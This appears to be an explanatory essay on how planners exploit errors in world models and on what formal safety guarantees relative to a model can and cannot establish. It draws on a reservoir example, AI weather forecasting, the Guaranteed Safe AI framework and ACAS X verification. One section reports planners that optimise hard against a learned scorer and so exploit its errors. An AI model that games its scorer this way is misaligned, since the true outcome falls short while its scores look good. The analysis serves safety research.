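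Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens on average even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation one. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the option that looks best falls short of its estimate by that much on average.

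The disappointment grows with the number of options searched, even if the model stays the same. For ten equally good options it is about 1.5 standard deviations of the model's error, for 100 about 2.5 and for 1,000 about 3.2. If the reservoir model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 m and the search covers 1,000 equally good schedules, the predicted peak for the chosen schedule will be about 0.32 m too low. The effect is weaker when some options are much better than others, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of the paper's simulated figures.

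Systematic gaps can be worse than noise. The reservoir model predicts a rise of at most 0.4 m, so it allows the controller to hold water at any level up to 9.6 m. With the upstream dam, which the model omits, the true maximum rise is 1.0 m, so holding is unsafe above 9.0 m. The same omission does no harm when the reservoir is half empty. But a controller that stores as much water as the model permits will spend most of its time between 9.0 and 9.6 m, where the omission can cause a flood.

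#### Evidence for and against

Tests on ordinary data may not reveal that a planner will exploit a scorer's errors. The planners in *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) choose robot actions using a scorer learned from human and synthetic preference labels. Searching harder reduced the true return on every task but one. With a perfect scorer, harder search maintained or improved the return on every task but one, so search alone did not generally cause the decline. One learned scorer was correct on 88% of held-out comparisons, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value. Another scorer's correlation with true value was 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the proposals. These errors concern which outcomes are good rather than what will happen, but selecting plans by their scores affects both kinds of error in the same way.

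Planners do not always exploit a model's errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares a gradient-based optimizer, which might be expected to find these errors more efficiently, with planners that sample actions. Every planner's predictions were too optimistic, but by nearly the same amount (2.05 to 2.19 units of return when planning ten steps ahead). A model that overrates every plan equally still ranks them correctly. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on one simulated task, and suggests that a short prediction horizon and constant replanning keep them small. A common defence is to penalise plans whose predictions are uncertain, but this helps only if the model's uncertainty is high where it is wrong.

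A planner can also fail to benefit from a model even when it doesn't exploit the model's errors. World action models propose an action and predict an image of its result. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had one propose 16 actions at each of 48 moments in simulated kitchen tasks, then ran every action from the same saved state to see which succeeded. Random choice would have succeeded 68.9% of the time and perfect choice 79.2%. On these proposals, the three methods they compared for scoring the predictions reached 66.7% to 68.8%, no better than chance. In a second test with 64 moments, random choice gave 50.2%, perfect choice 59.4% and the best scoring method 51.6%.

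The samples are small, since the choice of action affected success at only six of the 48 moments in the first test. It is also unclear whether the images didn't show the relevant differences or the scores didn't reflect them. Alrasheed and colleagues had better results. Success rose from 65% to 77% when a latent model chose among eight actions that a separate policy proposed, but their model could compare its predictions with nearby targets from an expert's run.

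### Relations that change when somebody intervenes

Suppose that for years human operators released water only in wet hours, when inflow was 0.4 m, and held it only in dry hours, when inflow was zero. In their logs, the level fell by 0.1 m in every hour of releasing and stayed constant in every hour of holding. A model trained on these logs, which don't record rain, will predict that holding never raises the level. Its forecasts will be correct as long as the same operators remain in charge. But if a planner uses the model to store as much water as possible, the planner will hold water in wet hours too, and the level will rise by 0.4 m in each of those hours.

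A record of the rain would fix this model. The problem is harder when people change their behaviour in response to a new policy. The Lucas critique, from the economist Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), describes this problem in the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The relations in those models summarised decisions by households and firms, which depended partly on what people expected the government to do. A new policy would change those expectations and therefore the relations, so a model could forecast well under the old policy and still mispredict the effects of a new one.

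The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. If people expect 2% inflation and it turns out to be 4%, unemployment is 4%. A statistician looking at such years would conclude that two extra points of inflation reduce unemployment by one point. But if the government then aims for 4% inflation every year, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly. Unemployment returns to 5%, while inflation stays at 4%.

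Lucas's argument applies more to some relations in a model than to others. Releasing half a metre of water lowers the reservoir by half a metre whatever anyone expects. But the timing of the upstream dam's releases may well depend on how its operators expect the reservoir below to behave, so years of records under the old controller could mislead engineers about the new one.

#### Recovering the right variables

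Data from purposeful behaviour can also make it harder for a model to learn the state of the environment. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a method for training latent models. LeJEPA gives similar representations to observations that belong together, such as two nearby video frames, while forcing the representations as a whole to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The Gaussian requirement stops the model from giving every observation the same representation.

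The method provably recovers an environment's true variables, apart from a rotation, if those variables are independent and Gaussian and change in a particular simple way. For example, if each variable has a correlation of 0.9 between one observation and the next, a representation that is linear in the variable keeps that correlation, while a purely quadratic distortion lowers it to 0.9², or 0.81, and a cubic one to 0.73. Training favors representations that stay similar from one observation to the next, so it favors the undistorted variable. A second proof shows that, within a wider class of environments with independent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian variables allow this guarantee.

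To test the theory, the researchers trained models on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they sampled the arm's positions from a Gaussian distribution, a linear readout of the representation recovered up to 95% of the variation in the joint angles. It recovered at most 50% when the images came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm purposefully. Those episodes broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't identify which one mattered most. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration closer to a random walk. That is easy with a simulated arm, but operators wouldn't let a controller run a full reservoir at random. The theorem also covers only how a model represents states, and the model must still learn how actions change them.

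### Forecasts that affect their own accuracy

A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. The sociologist Robert Merton used this example in 1948 to explain what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If a flood warning prompts engineers to open a relief channel in time, the flood doesn't come and the warning looks like a mistake.

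Suppose tomorrow's reservoir level will be 9.0 m if nobody upstream reacts. The controller publishes its forecast, and the upstream dam's operators release enough water to fill half the room that the forecast leaves below 10 m. A forecast of 9.0 m leaves 1.0 m of room, so they add 0.5 m and the level reaches 9.5 m. If the controller forecasts 9.5 m the next time conditions are the same, they add 0.25 m and the level reaches 9.25 m. Further corrections converge on 9.33 m, the only forecast f that remains true after people have reacted to it:

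f = 9.0 + 0.5(10 − f)

Corrections don't always converge. If the operators add 1.2 times the available room, a forecast of 9.0 m leads to a level of 10.2 m, which is a flood. A forecast of 10.2 m leaves no room, so the operators add nothing and the level is 9.0 m. A controller that always publishes the last outcome as its next forecast will alternate between the two forecasts and be wrong every time.

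Accuracy may also be the wrong goal for such a forecast. When the operators fill half the room, a false forecast of 10 m keeps the level at 9.0 m, which is safer than the 9.33 m that results from the accurate forecast. In the bank's case, a forecast of failure and a forecast of survival could each come true if trusted, so training a system only on its accuracy score does not favor the forecast of survival.

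### Why a weather forecast earns trust

A forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't affect whether it rains, and anyone can check it by the next evening. Forecasters can therefore score thousands of forecasts under much the same conditions in which people will use the next one.

Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, tested Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones model on storms from 2023 to 2025, after settling its design using storms from 2022. Google has also published the model's live forecasts since June 2025. For 2023 and 2024, the model's average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 km, against 370 km for the leading physics-based global system. A forecaster can rely on these figures without understanding how the model works, provided that future storms resemble past ones.

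An intervention that nobody has tried has no track record. Suppose engineers consider opening an emergency gate that would lower the reservoir by 3 m an hour, six times faster than any earlier release. The banks might slump when the water drops that quickly, and ten years of accurate hourly forecasts with the gate shut don't test that. Engineers can use physics, small trials and experience from other dams, but they need to argue that each applies here. Even after they open the gate, they will see only one outcome and won't know what would have happened if they had kept it shut. *ForecastBench-Sim* could observe both outcomes only because its world was simulated and easy to copy.

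### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Even a long record of daily scores may reveal little about events that were absent from it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. The removed storms served as artificial gray swans, which are events that are physically possible but missing from the historical record.

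The researchers prepared five training sets from weather data for 1979 to 2015. One was complete. Another left out every sample with a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above, which removed a quarter of the data. A control set was the same size as that reduced set but kept all the strong storms. The last two left out strong storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the Western Pacific. They trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

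Lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and the threshold for Category 5 in these data was 970 hPa. Networks trained on data that included strong storms forecast Hurricane Lee of 2023 fairly well, and almost all of their forecasts fell below the threshold. Every forecast from the networks trained without those storms had Lee weakening at first and then staying above 980 hPa. Across the 20 storms, these networks likewise forecast moderate storms where devastating ones occurred, and nothing in their output signalled a problem. They scored about as well as the other networks on ordinary global weather, so the usual tests would not have revealed the gap.

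Networks trained without strong storms from only one ocean did much better there, though usually not as well as networks trained on all the data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found a similar pattern in the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, but the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Two AI models still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data included storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers think the models learned from those storms, and found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker ones.

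Researchers disagree about how well AI models handle record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared single forecasts from AI models and a physics-based model for 2018 and 2020. The physics-based model was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges, and the AI models made larger errors when an event broke the record by a wider margin.

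In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) consider that comparison unfair because the AI models in it learned to forecast an average of the possible outcomes. If a city is equally likely to reach 38 or 42 °C, such a model will forecast 40 °C and never predict a record of 41 °C. They therefore used heat data for 2022 to compare systems that produce many possible forecasts. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based set, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9% to 16%, but the AI models remained better on most other measures.

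This is good evidence that current AI models can forecast many local records, but it doesn't contradict the experiment with FourCastNet. A record for one place and month may be ordinary weather elsewhere in the training data, whereas that experiment removed strong tropical storms worldwide from the training data. Performance also varies with what is being forecast. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the best AI model predicted positions better than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025, but it still tended to underestimate peak winds. Some of that bias probably comes from coarse training data that understate the winds. WeatherNext Cyclones also learned from a separate database of observed storms, and it forecast intensity better than a specialised physics-based model.

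Researchers can also try to supply the missing examples. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used a weather model to find small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would send it towards the east coast of the United States. The simulated storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. Storms like this could be added to training data, but someone first has to think of the kind of event that is missing.

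## What a formal guarantee relative to a model says

A test covers only the cases that somebody tries. A formal proof can cover every case that a model allows, including storms stronger than any on record. It supports a statement of this form:

*If the environment behaves as world model M allows, then policy P meets specification S with probability at least p.*

The proof shows that the guarantee holds if the reservoir behaves as M allows. To apply the guarantee to a real reservoir, an engineer also needs to know that the reservoir behaves this way, which the proof does not establish. The evidence for that has to come from gauges, maps and experience.

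No proof inside M can establish that M fits the real world. Engineers in two valleys, one with an upstream dam and one without, could write down the same model. Every theorem about the model would hold in both valleys, but the model would fit only one of them, so no theorem about it can show which valley a controller is in. An engineer could prove that M follows from a more detailed model containing every stream in the catchment, but would then need to establish that the more detailed model fits the valley.

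The same limit applies to language models that plan for robots. In *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a language model works out a plan while a formal verifier checks its intermediate plans against a written description of the task. The verifier can stop the model as soon as it reaches a valid plan, before further reasoning spoils the plan. Xu and colleagues state that any guarantee is relative to that description and does not cover omissions from the symbolic model or failures of perception and physical execution.

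### A correct proof and a flooded reservoir

Suppose the reservoir controller releases 0.5 m whenever the level is above 9.6 m and otherwise releases nothing. As before, its model allows up to 0.4 m of inflow an hour, and the level must stay at or below 10 m.

To prove the policy safe in the model, start from any level of at most 10 m and consider the next hour.

- If the level is 9.6 m or lower, the controller holds the water, and the next level is at most 9.6 + 0.4 = 10.0 m.
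- If the level is above 9.6 m, the controller releases water, and the next level is at most 10.0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 9.9 m.

In both cases the next level is at most 10 m, so the same argument applies to every later hour. A reservoir that starts within the limit therefore stays within it forever. The probability p is 1, and the proof doesn't depend on how likely rain is. It covers a year of continuous maximum inflow, which no test is likely to include.

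If the upstream dam releases water when the level is 9.6 m, the controller holds, ordinary inflow adds 0.4 m and the dam adds 0.6 m, so the level reaches 10.6 m. If both inflows continue for the next two hours, the level climbs to 11.1 m and then 11.6 m, even though the controller releases 0.5 m each hour.

The proof contains no error. Both of its cases assume that inflow is at most 0.4 m, so the guarantee never covered an hour with higher inflow. An engineer can use the proof to find the assumption that failed and the others that need checking in the real reservoir: that the gate lowers the level by the full 0.5 m, that the gauge is accurate, and that the controller acts every hour.

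### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that would base the safety of advanced AI on guarantees of this kind. Each approach has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the paper's formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification gives each combination of policy and model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding a flood. The verifier computes or estimates that score, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. Ideally, the public would decide through collective deliberation how much risk to permit.

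Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, it could prove from a gate controller's code that a water-level reading above 9.6 m always triggers a command to open the gate. It could not prove that the command prevents a flood, because that depends on how the water behaves.

The model returns a set of distributions so that modellers can leave some things unspecified. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and interpretably. The model lists a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the system is safe under each. The reservoir model treats inflow this way, and uncertainty sets extend the idea to whole models.

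The framework ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Low on the scale | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data; 1: a learned black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
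| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges assess the system | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

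Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the top three verifier levels strong enough. Level 8, which the table omits, is a search that can also report how much it has not covered when it stops.

The reservoir proof fits in a few lines, so its verifier is at level 10. Its specification is at level 3, and so is its world model if hydrologists have audited the equation. The reservoir floods despite these levels. A high level on one scale does not make up for a gap elsewhere, and the world-model scale mostly reflects how people built and checked a model, so the equation could reach level 3 even if the hydrologists who audited it had never heard of the dam.

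The definition separately requires the world model to be complete. The model should include every future effect of the AI system and its environment that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate these effects by allowing for more than will happen. It can omit everything else, such as the colour of the gate in a flood model. A model that allowed for inflow of up to 1.0 m an hour would have covered the dam's effect without representing the dam, and the 9.6 m policy would then have failed verification.

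The reservoir controller therefore does not meet the definition, even though its proof is correct. Its verifier cannot detect this because checking completeness requires comparing the model with the world, and the verifier has only the model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. However, outsiders can dispute a stated limit more easily than they can notice that the model omits a dam. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can meet the completeness requirement in a complex environment.

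### When the model is right most of the time

A proof can still be worth something if its model is occasionally wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose that a verifier has proved a property over n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. The property then holds in the real environment with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the model is right at all n steps, the real sequence of events is one that the model allows, so the proof covers it. The bound is the probability that the model is right at all n steps. With hourly steps and e = 0.001, it is 97.6% over a day and about 0.02% over a year.

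The yearly figure is the probability that the model is right in all 8,760 hours. Many errors are harmless, such as one involving a release from the dam into a half-empty reservoir, so the figure does not mean that a flood is nearly certain, only that the bound provides almost no assurance over a year.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier. However, 365 daily guarantees of 97.6% multiply to the same 0.02% for the year, so repeating the proof doesn't improve the yearly guarantee unless somebody learns more about the model in between.

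Some proofs give a probability below 1 even inside the model. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a more general result that covers these. If each of two systems can match any move of the other, up to an error of e in probability, then the probability of any property over n steps differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. So if a controller meets its specification with 99% probability over 24 hourly steps in the model, and e is 0.001, it does so with at least 96.6% probability in the environment. The bound is tight, meaning that some pairs of systems differ by exactly this much, so no proof can improve on it without further information about the errors.

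The bound also requires e to hold at each step, whatever has happened before, and not just on average over many steps. Suppose the dam's operators begin two releases in every 1,000 hours. The average chance of a release beginning in a given hour is 0.002, which would give a ten-hour guarantee of 98%. But if they begin releases only during storms, and storms take up 20 of those 1,000 hours, the hourly chance during a storm is about 0.1. The guarantee for a ten-hour storm is only 35%.

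### The simulation lemma

A related result concerns total or average reward instead of a single pass or fail. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, designed an algorithm that learns a model of an unknown environment while acting in it, and they needed to know how accurate the model had to be. Their simulation lemma covers an environment with N states. Suppose that every transition probability and every expected reward in the model is within α of its true value. Then the model predicts a policy's average reward over T steps to within ε, provided α is no larger than a constant times

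(ε / (N T G))²

where G is the largest possible average reward. (The policy's average must also settle down within about T steps.) Doubling the number of steps requires a model four times as accurate, and so does doubling the number of states.

Later versions usually apply a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes each reward count slightly less than the one before. The total then depends mostly on the next 1/(1 − γ) steps. Let e be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any set of next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right, the standard lemma limits the error in the predicted total to

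γe / (1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this limit is far too high over long periods. The usual proof adds a new error of e at every step, until the errors add up to more than all the probability there is. They instead tracked how much of the two distributions still overlaps. At least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − e)ᵗ remains after t steps, as in the bound for proved properties. The resulting limit is

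1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

and they gave a pair of environments that reaches it exactly.

Suppose the controller earns one point for each hour that the reservoir is within its limit, and earns every point in the model. With e = 0.001 and a discount whose effective horizon is about 24 hours, both formulas limit the loss in the real environment to about 2% of the points. With an effective horizon of a year, the standard lemma allows a loss of 876%, which is meaningless, and the tight formula allows 90%.

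Points are also a poor measure of safety when a single flood is unacceptable, because a controller that floods a town for one hour a year loses almost none of them. The (1 − e)ⁿ bound is closer to what a specification of "never above 10 m" requires.

#### What the lemma does not cover

The lemma compares a model and an environment that have the same states, and Kearns and Singh assume that the agent can observe the state. A missing variable violates these assumptions. The real level after an hour of holding at 9.6 m depends on whether the dam is releasing, so "9.6 m, holding" has no single set of transition probabilities for the model to approximate.

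Kearns and Singh's algorithm treats a state as known only after trying every action there many times. In its model, all other states become a single dead end with no reward. A policy that does well in this pessimistic model will therefore do about as well or better in the real environment. But the method works only if the agent can tell that a state is unfamiliar. At the reservoir, a reading of 9.6 m looks the same whether or not a surge is coming, and the controller may have seen that reading thousands of times.

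### Why the error rate is hard to know

All these bounds take e as given. For an incomplete model, e consists largely of the probability of events that the model omits, which can't be calculated from the model. Engineers who had not heard of the dam might estimate e from the accuracy of their gauge and the rainfall records, and get a tiny number that leaves out the main source of error. Logged outcomes can help to estimate e, but only for conditions like those in the log.

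The error rate also depends on what the controller does. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a form of the simulation lemma that averages the model's error over the states and actions the policy reaches in the model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another form, which splits the error into the model's error on its training data and the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data.

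For example, suppose that floating debris can jam the reservoir's gate when the water is high, so the model is wrong once in 10,000 hours below 9 m but once in 100 hours above it. With the same dam and model, the 24-hour bound is 99.8% for human operators who keep the level below 9 m, but 78.6% for a controller that stores as much water as the model permits and so stays above 9 m.

If e held for every state and action, even a planner that searched for the model's mistakes could do only limited damage. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the model would fall short of the truly best policy by at most twice their bound. But establishing such an e would require testing the model in states no one has visited, including dangerous ones. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that since the bounds are already tight, improvements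 have to come from the objective models are trained on rather than from better analysis of their errors.

### A real case: aircraft collision avoidance

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to help pilots avoid mid-air collisions. When another aircraft comes too close, the system tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit a climb or descent. It chooses among these advisories using a large table of scores, which its designers computed from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked the table as part of the system's development in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015).

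The property was that two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Nothing can guarantee this from every starting point, since the aircraft may already be too close to avoid one. The researchers therefore worked out a safe region for each advisory, a set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory avoids a near collision.

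They did not reuse the designers' probabilistic model. Their own model described continuous motion, with these assumptions:

- The system knows the position and velocity of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the pilot's own aircraft does not turn.
- The pilot begins to follow most advisories within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity.

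Within this model, no near collision ever occurs if the aircraft start in a safe region and the system issues only advisories that are safe at that moment. A theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step, confirmed the proof. The proof covers infinitely many flight paths, because the pilot may climb or descend harder than the advisory requires.

#### What the comparison found

The proof concerned the safe regions, so the researchers still had to check whether the table's advice stayed inside them. They turned each region into a set of inequalities that a computer could check without simulating any flights, then tested all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. With a three-second delay in the pilot's response, 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples, where the table's advice was outside the safe region although another advisory would have been provably safe.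 The remaining 97.7% included points where no advisory was provably safe.

In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing towards another that is descending, and the two would pass without coming too close. The table's advice is not to climb, and if the pilot responds by levelling off, a near collision follows about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the problem mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the designers began to improve those estimates.

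Many other counterexamples were false alarms. The model assumed that the pilot would follow an advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extended the proof to advisories that a later one could still correct. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react. The first model had been too pessimistic, which took up engineers' time but did not hide any danger. Leaving out turns by the other aircraft is a more serious gap, because it can make a dangerous situation look safe.

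#### What stayed outside the proof

The original analysis did not cover encounters with several aircraft, encounters with another aircraft that has its own collision-avoidance system, or adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. It also covered the table only partly, because the researchers checked only the table's points, and the system interpolates between them in flight. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

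Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later relaxed some of the assumptions in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. They treated an encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may manoeuvre, even in ways that make a collision more likely, and identified conditions under which the pilot can always avoid a near collision. They still had to limit the other aircraft's acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

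In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) applied a similar approach to neural networks that issue vertical advisories. They proved the networks safe for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed all the unsafe regions in others. These results also hold only relative to a model of how the aircraft and pilots behave.

The assumption that pilots follow their advisories may also be false. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after air traffic control and TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, gave conflicting advice. A proof that assumes pilots follow the system's advisories does not cover a pilot who follows the controller instead.

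## Guarding against every model in a set

An engineer who doubts that inflow stays below 0.4 m an hour can write down a range of possible behaviours, called an uncertainty set, and approve a policy only if it is safe under all of them. A proof that covers the whole set applies to the real reservoir as long as the reservoir behaves like some member of the set, even if nobody knows which one.

The set has to be large enough to include the true model. But the policy has to be safe under even the worst model in the set, so each model added makes the controller more cautious, and if the set is large enough, no policy is safe for every model in it.

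### Nondeterminism and sound abstraction

A nondeterministic model, such as the reservoir model with its range of inflows, lists what may happen next without attaching probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues warn against treating "nondeterministic" as a synonym for "probabilistic". If a probabilistic model gives a surge a one in 1,000 chance, a policy that floods during surges can still pass with a score of 99.9%, but the same policy fails under a nondeterministic model that allows the surge at all.

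A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows everything the real system can do. One can test for soundness by translating the real system's state into the simplified model's terms before and after a step. The abstraction is sound if the simplified model always allows a step from the first translated state to the second.

For example, suppose a simplified reservoir model records the level only in half-metre bands. The level is in the band from 8.0 to 8.5 m, the controller releases no water, and inflow can raise the level by up to 0.4 m an hour. The real level could rise from 8.3 to 8.6 m in the first hour, so a sound model must allow a move to the next band. For the same reason, it must allow a move to the band from 9.0 to 9.5 m in the second hour. The model therefore allows a reservoir that starts at 8.0 m to pass 9.0 m within two hours, although the real one could reach only 8.8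 m.

Extra behaviour of this kind can make a verifier reject a safe policy, and it caused many of the false alarms about ACAS X, but it can't make the verifier accept a dangerous one. Narrower bands would reduce the false alarms, but the verifier would have to check more states.

This is also why a wide enough range of inflows can cover the upstream dam's effects even if the model leaves out the dam. The engineer only needs to know how large those effects can be, but one who has never heard of the dam may see no reason to make the range that wide.

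### Planning against the worst case

The robust Markov decision process is the standard tool when probabilities are available but uncertain. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state. People usually estimate those probabilities from data, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warned in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy can be very sensitive to them. Nilim and El Ghaoui and, independently, Iyengar (2002) in *Robust dynamic programming* developed methods that replace the estimated distribution for each state s and action a with a set of distributions, P(s, a), and look for the policy that performs best in the worst case.

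The calculation starts from the final step and works backwards with a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, the basic equation of planning:

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ min over p in P(s, a) of Eₚ[ r(s, a, s′) + Vₙ₊₁(s′) ]

Here Vₙ(s) is the total reward that the planner can guarantee from state s at step n. For each action, the planner finds the lowest expected sum of the immediate reward r and the value of the next state s′ under any distribution in the set. It then chooses the action for which this minimum is highest. If the only reward is one point for reaching the end without a flood, V is a guaranteed probability of avoiding one.

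Suppose the reservoir stands at 9.2 m, and the chance of 1.0 m of inflow in each hour is between 1% and 5%. Otherwise inflow is at most 0.4 m. With one hour left to plan, holding is safe with a guaranteed probability of only 95%, while releasing is certain to be safe because the level can't pass 9.7 m. With two hours left, the controller should release in both, and a flood then happens only if both hours bring 1.0 m of inflow. The guaranteed probability of safety is 1 − 0.05 × 0.05, or 99.75%.

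That figure is valid only if the 5% limit also holds just after an hour of high inflow. The limit wouldn't hold then in this valley, because the dam's releases can last three hours.

#### Rectangularity

The worst-case equation treats planning as a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution at each step. It assumes that the opponent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in another, a property called rectangularity. The name fits because in a rectangle, any horizontal position can go with any vertical one.

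Real causes often link these choices. If the dam makes one release a day, either every morning or every evening, and the engineers don't know which, there are only two candidate models, each with one surge a day. The equation treats mornings and evenings separately, so the resulting plan allows for a surge at both times and keeps the reservoir low all day. Iyengar acknowledges that an opponent with this much freedom is "not always appropriate".

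Keeping the two models separate would allow a better policy, since a controller could identify the right model after observing for one day. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example with two candidate models where a policy that remembers the first outcome can guarantee almost twice the long-run reward of the best policy without memory. But without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the problems grow. Rectangularity makes finding that worst case an ordinary planning problem from the opponent's side, which standard algorithms can solve. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) also notes that rectangular sets make the problem tractable but have a reputation for excessive caution.

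One compromise is to add a little memory to the state. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the opponent may depart from the expected behaviour at most k times, and the state includes a count of the departures so far. The count records everything that links one choice to the next, so a worst-case equation applies again. Grand-Clément points out that the decision maker then has to know the count, which may not be observable from the ordinary state.

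### A safe level for the reservoir

For a hard limit with no probabilities, engineers can use reachability analysis. It finds the unsafe set, which *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) defines as all the states from which failure is inevitable despite the best effort. The common Hamilton–Jacobi version gives each state x a value, the smallest safety margin that the system can guarantee from then on. With a bounded disturbance d, such as inflow, the value satisfies

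V(x) = min{ m(x), maxₐ min over d of V(x′) }

where m(x) is the margin now (10 m minus the level) and x′ is the next state. A negative value means that no policy can guarantee safety from x.

First, suppose inflow can be as high as 1.0 m in every hour, indefinitely. Any level above 10 m is unsafe by definition. A level above 9.5 m is also unsafe, because the reservoir can gain 0.5 m in an hour even while the controller releases water. By the same reasoning, one step further back, any level above 9.0 m is unsafe. After 21 steps, even an empty reservoir is unsafe, so no policy can pass.

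But this set includes behaviour that is impossible, since a dam that released water for ever would run dry. Suppose its operators confirm that surges last at most three hours, with at least 15 hours between the end of one and the start of the next. Then it is safe to release water whenever the level is above 8.0 m. In the worst case, the level is exactly 8.0 m when a surge begins, so the controller holds for the first hour and releases for the next two:

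8.0 → 9.0 → 9.5 → 10.0 m

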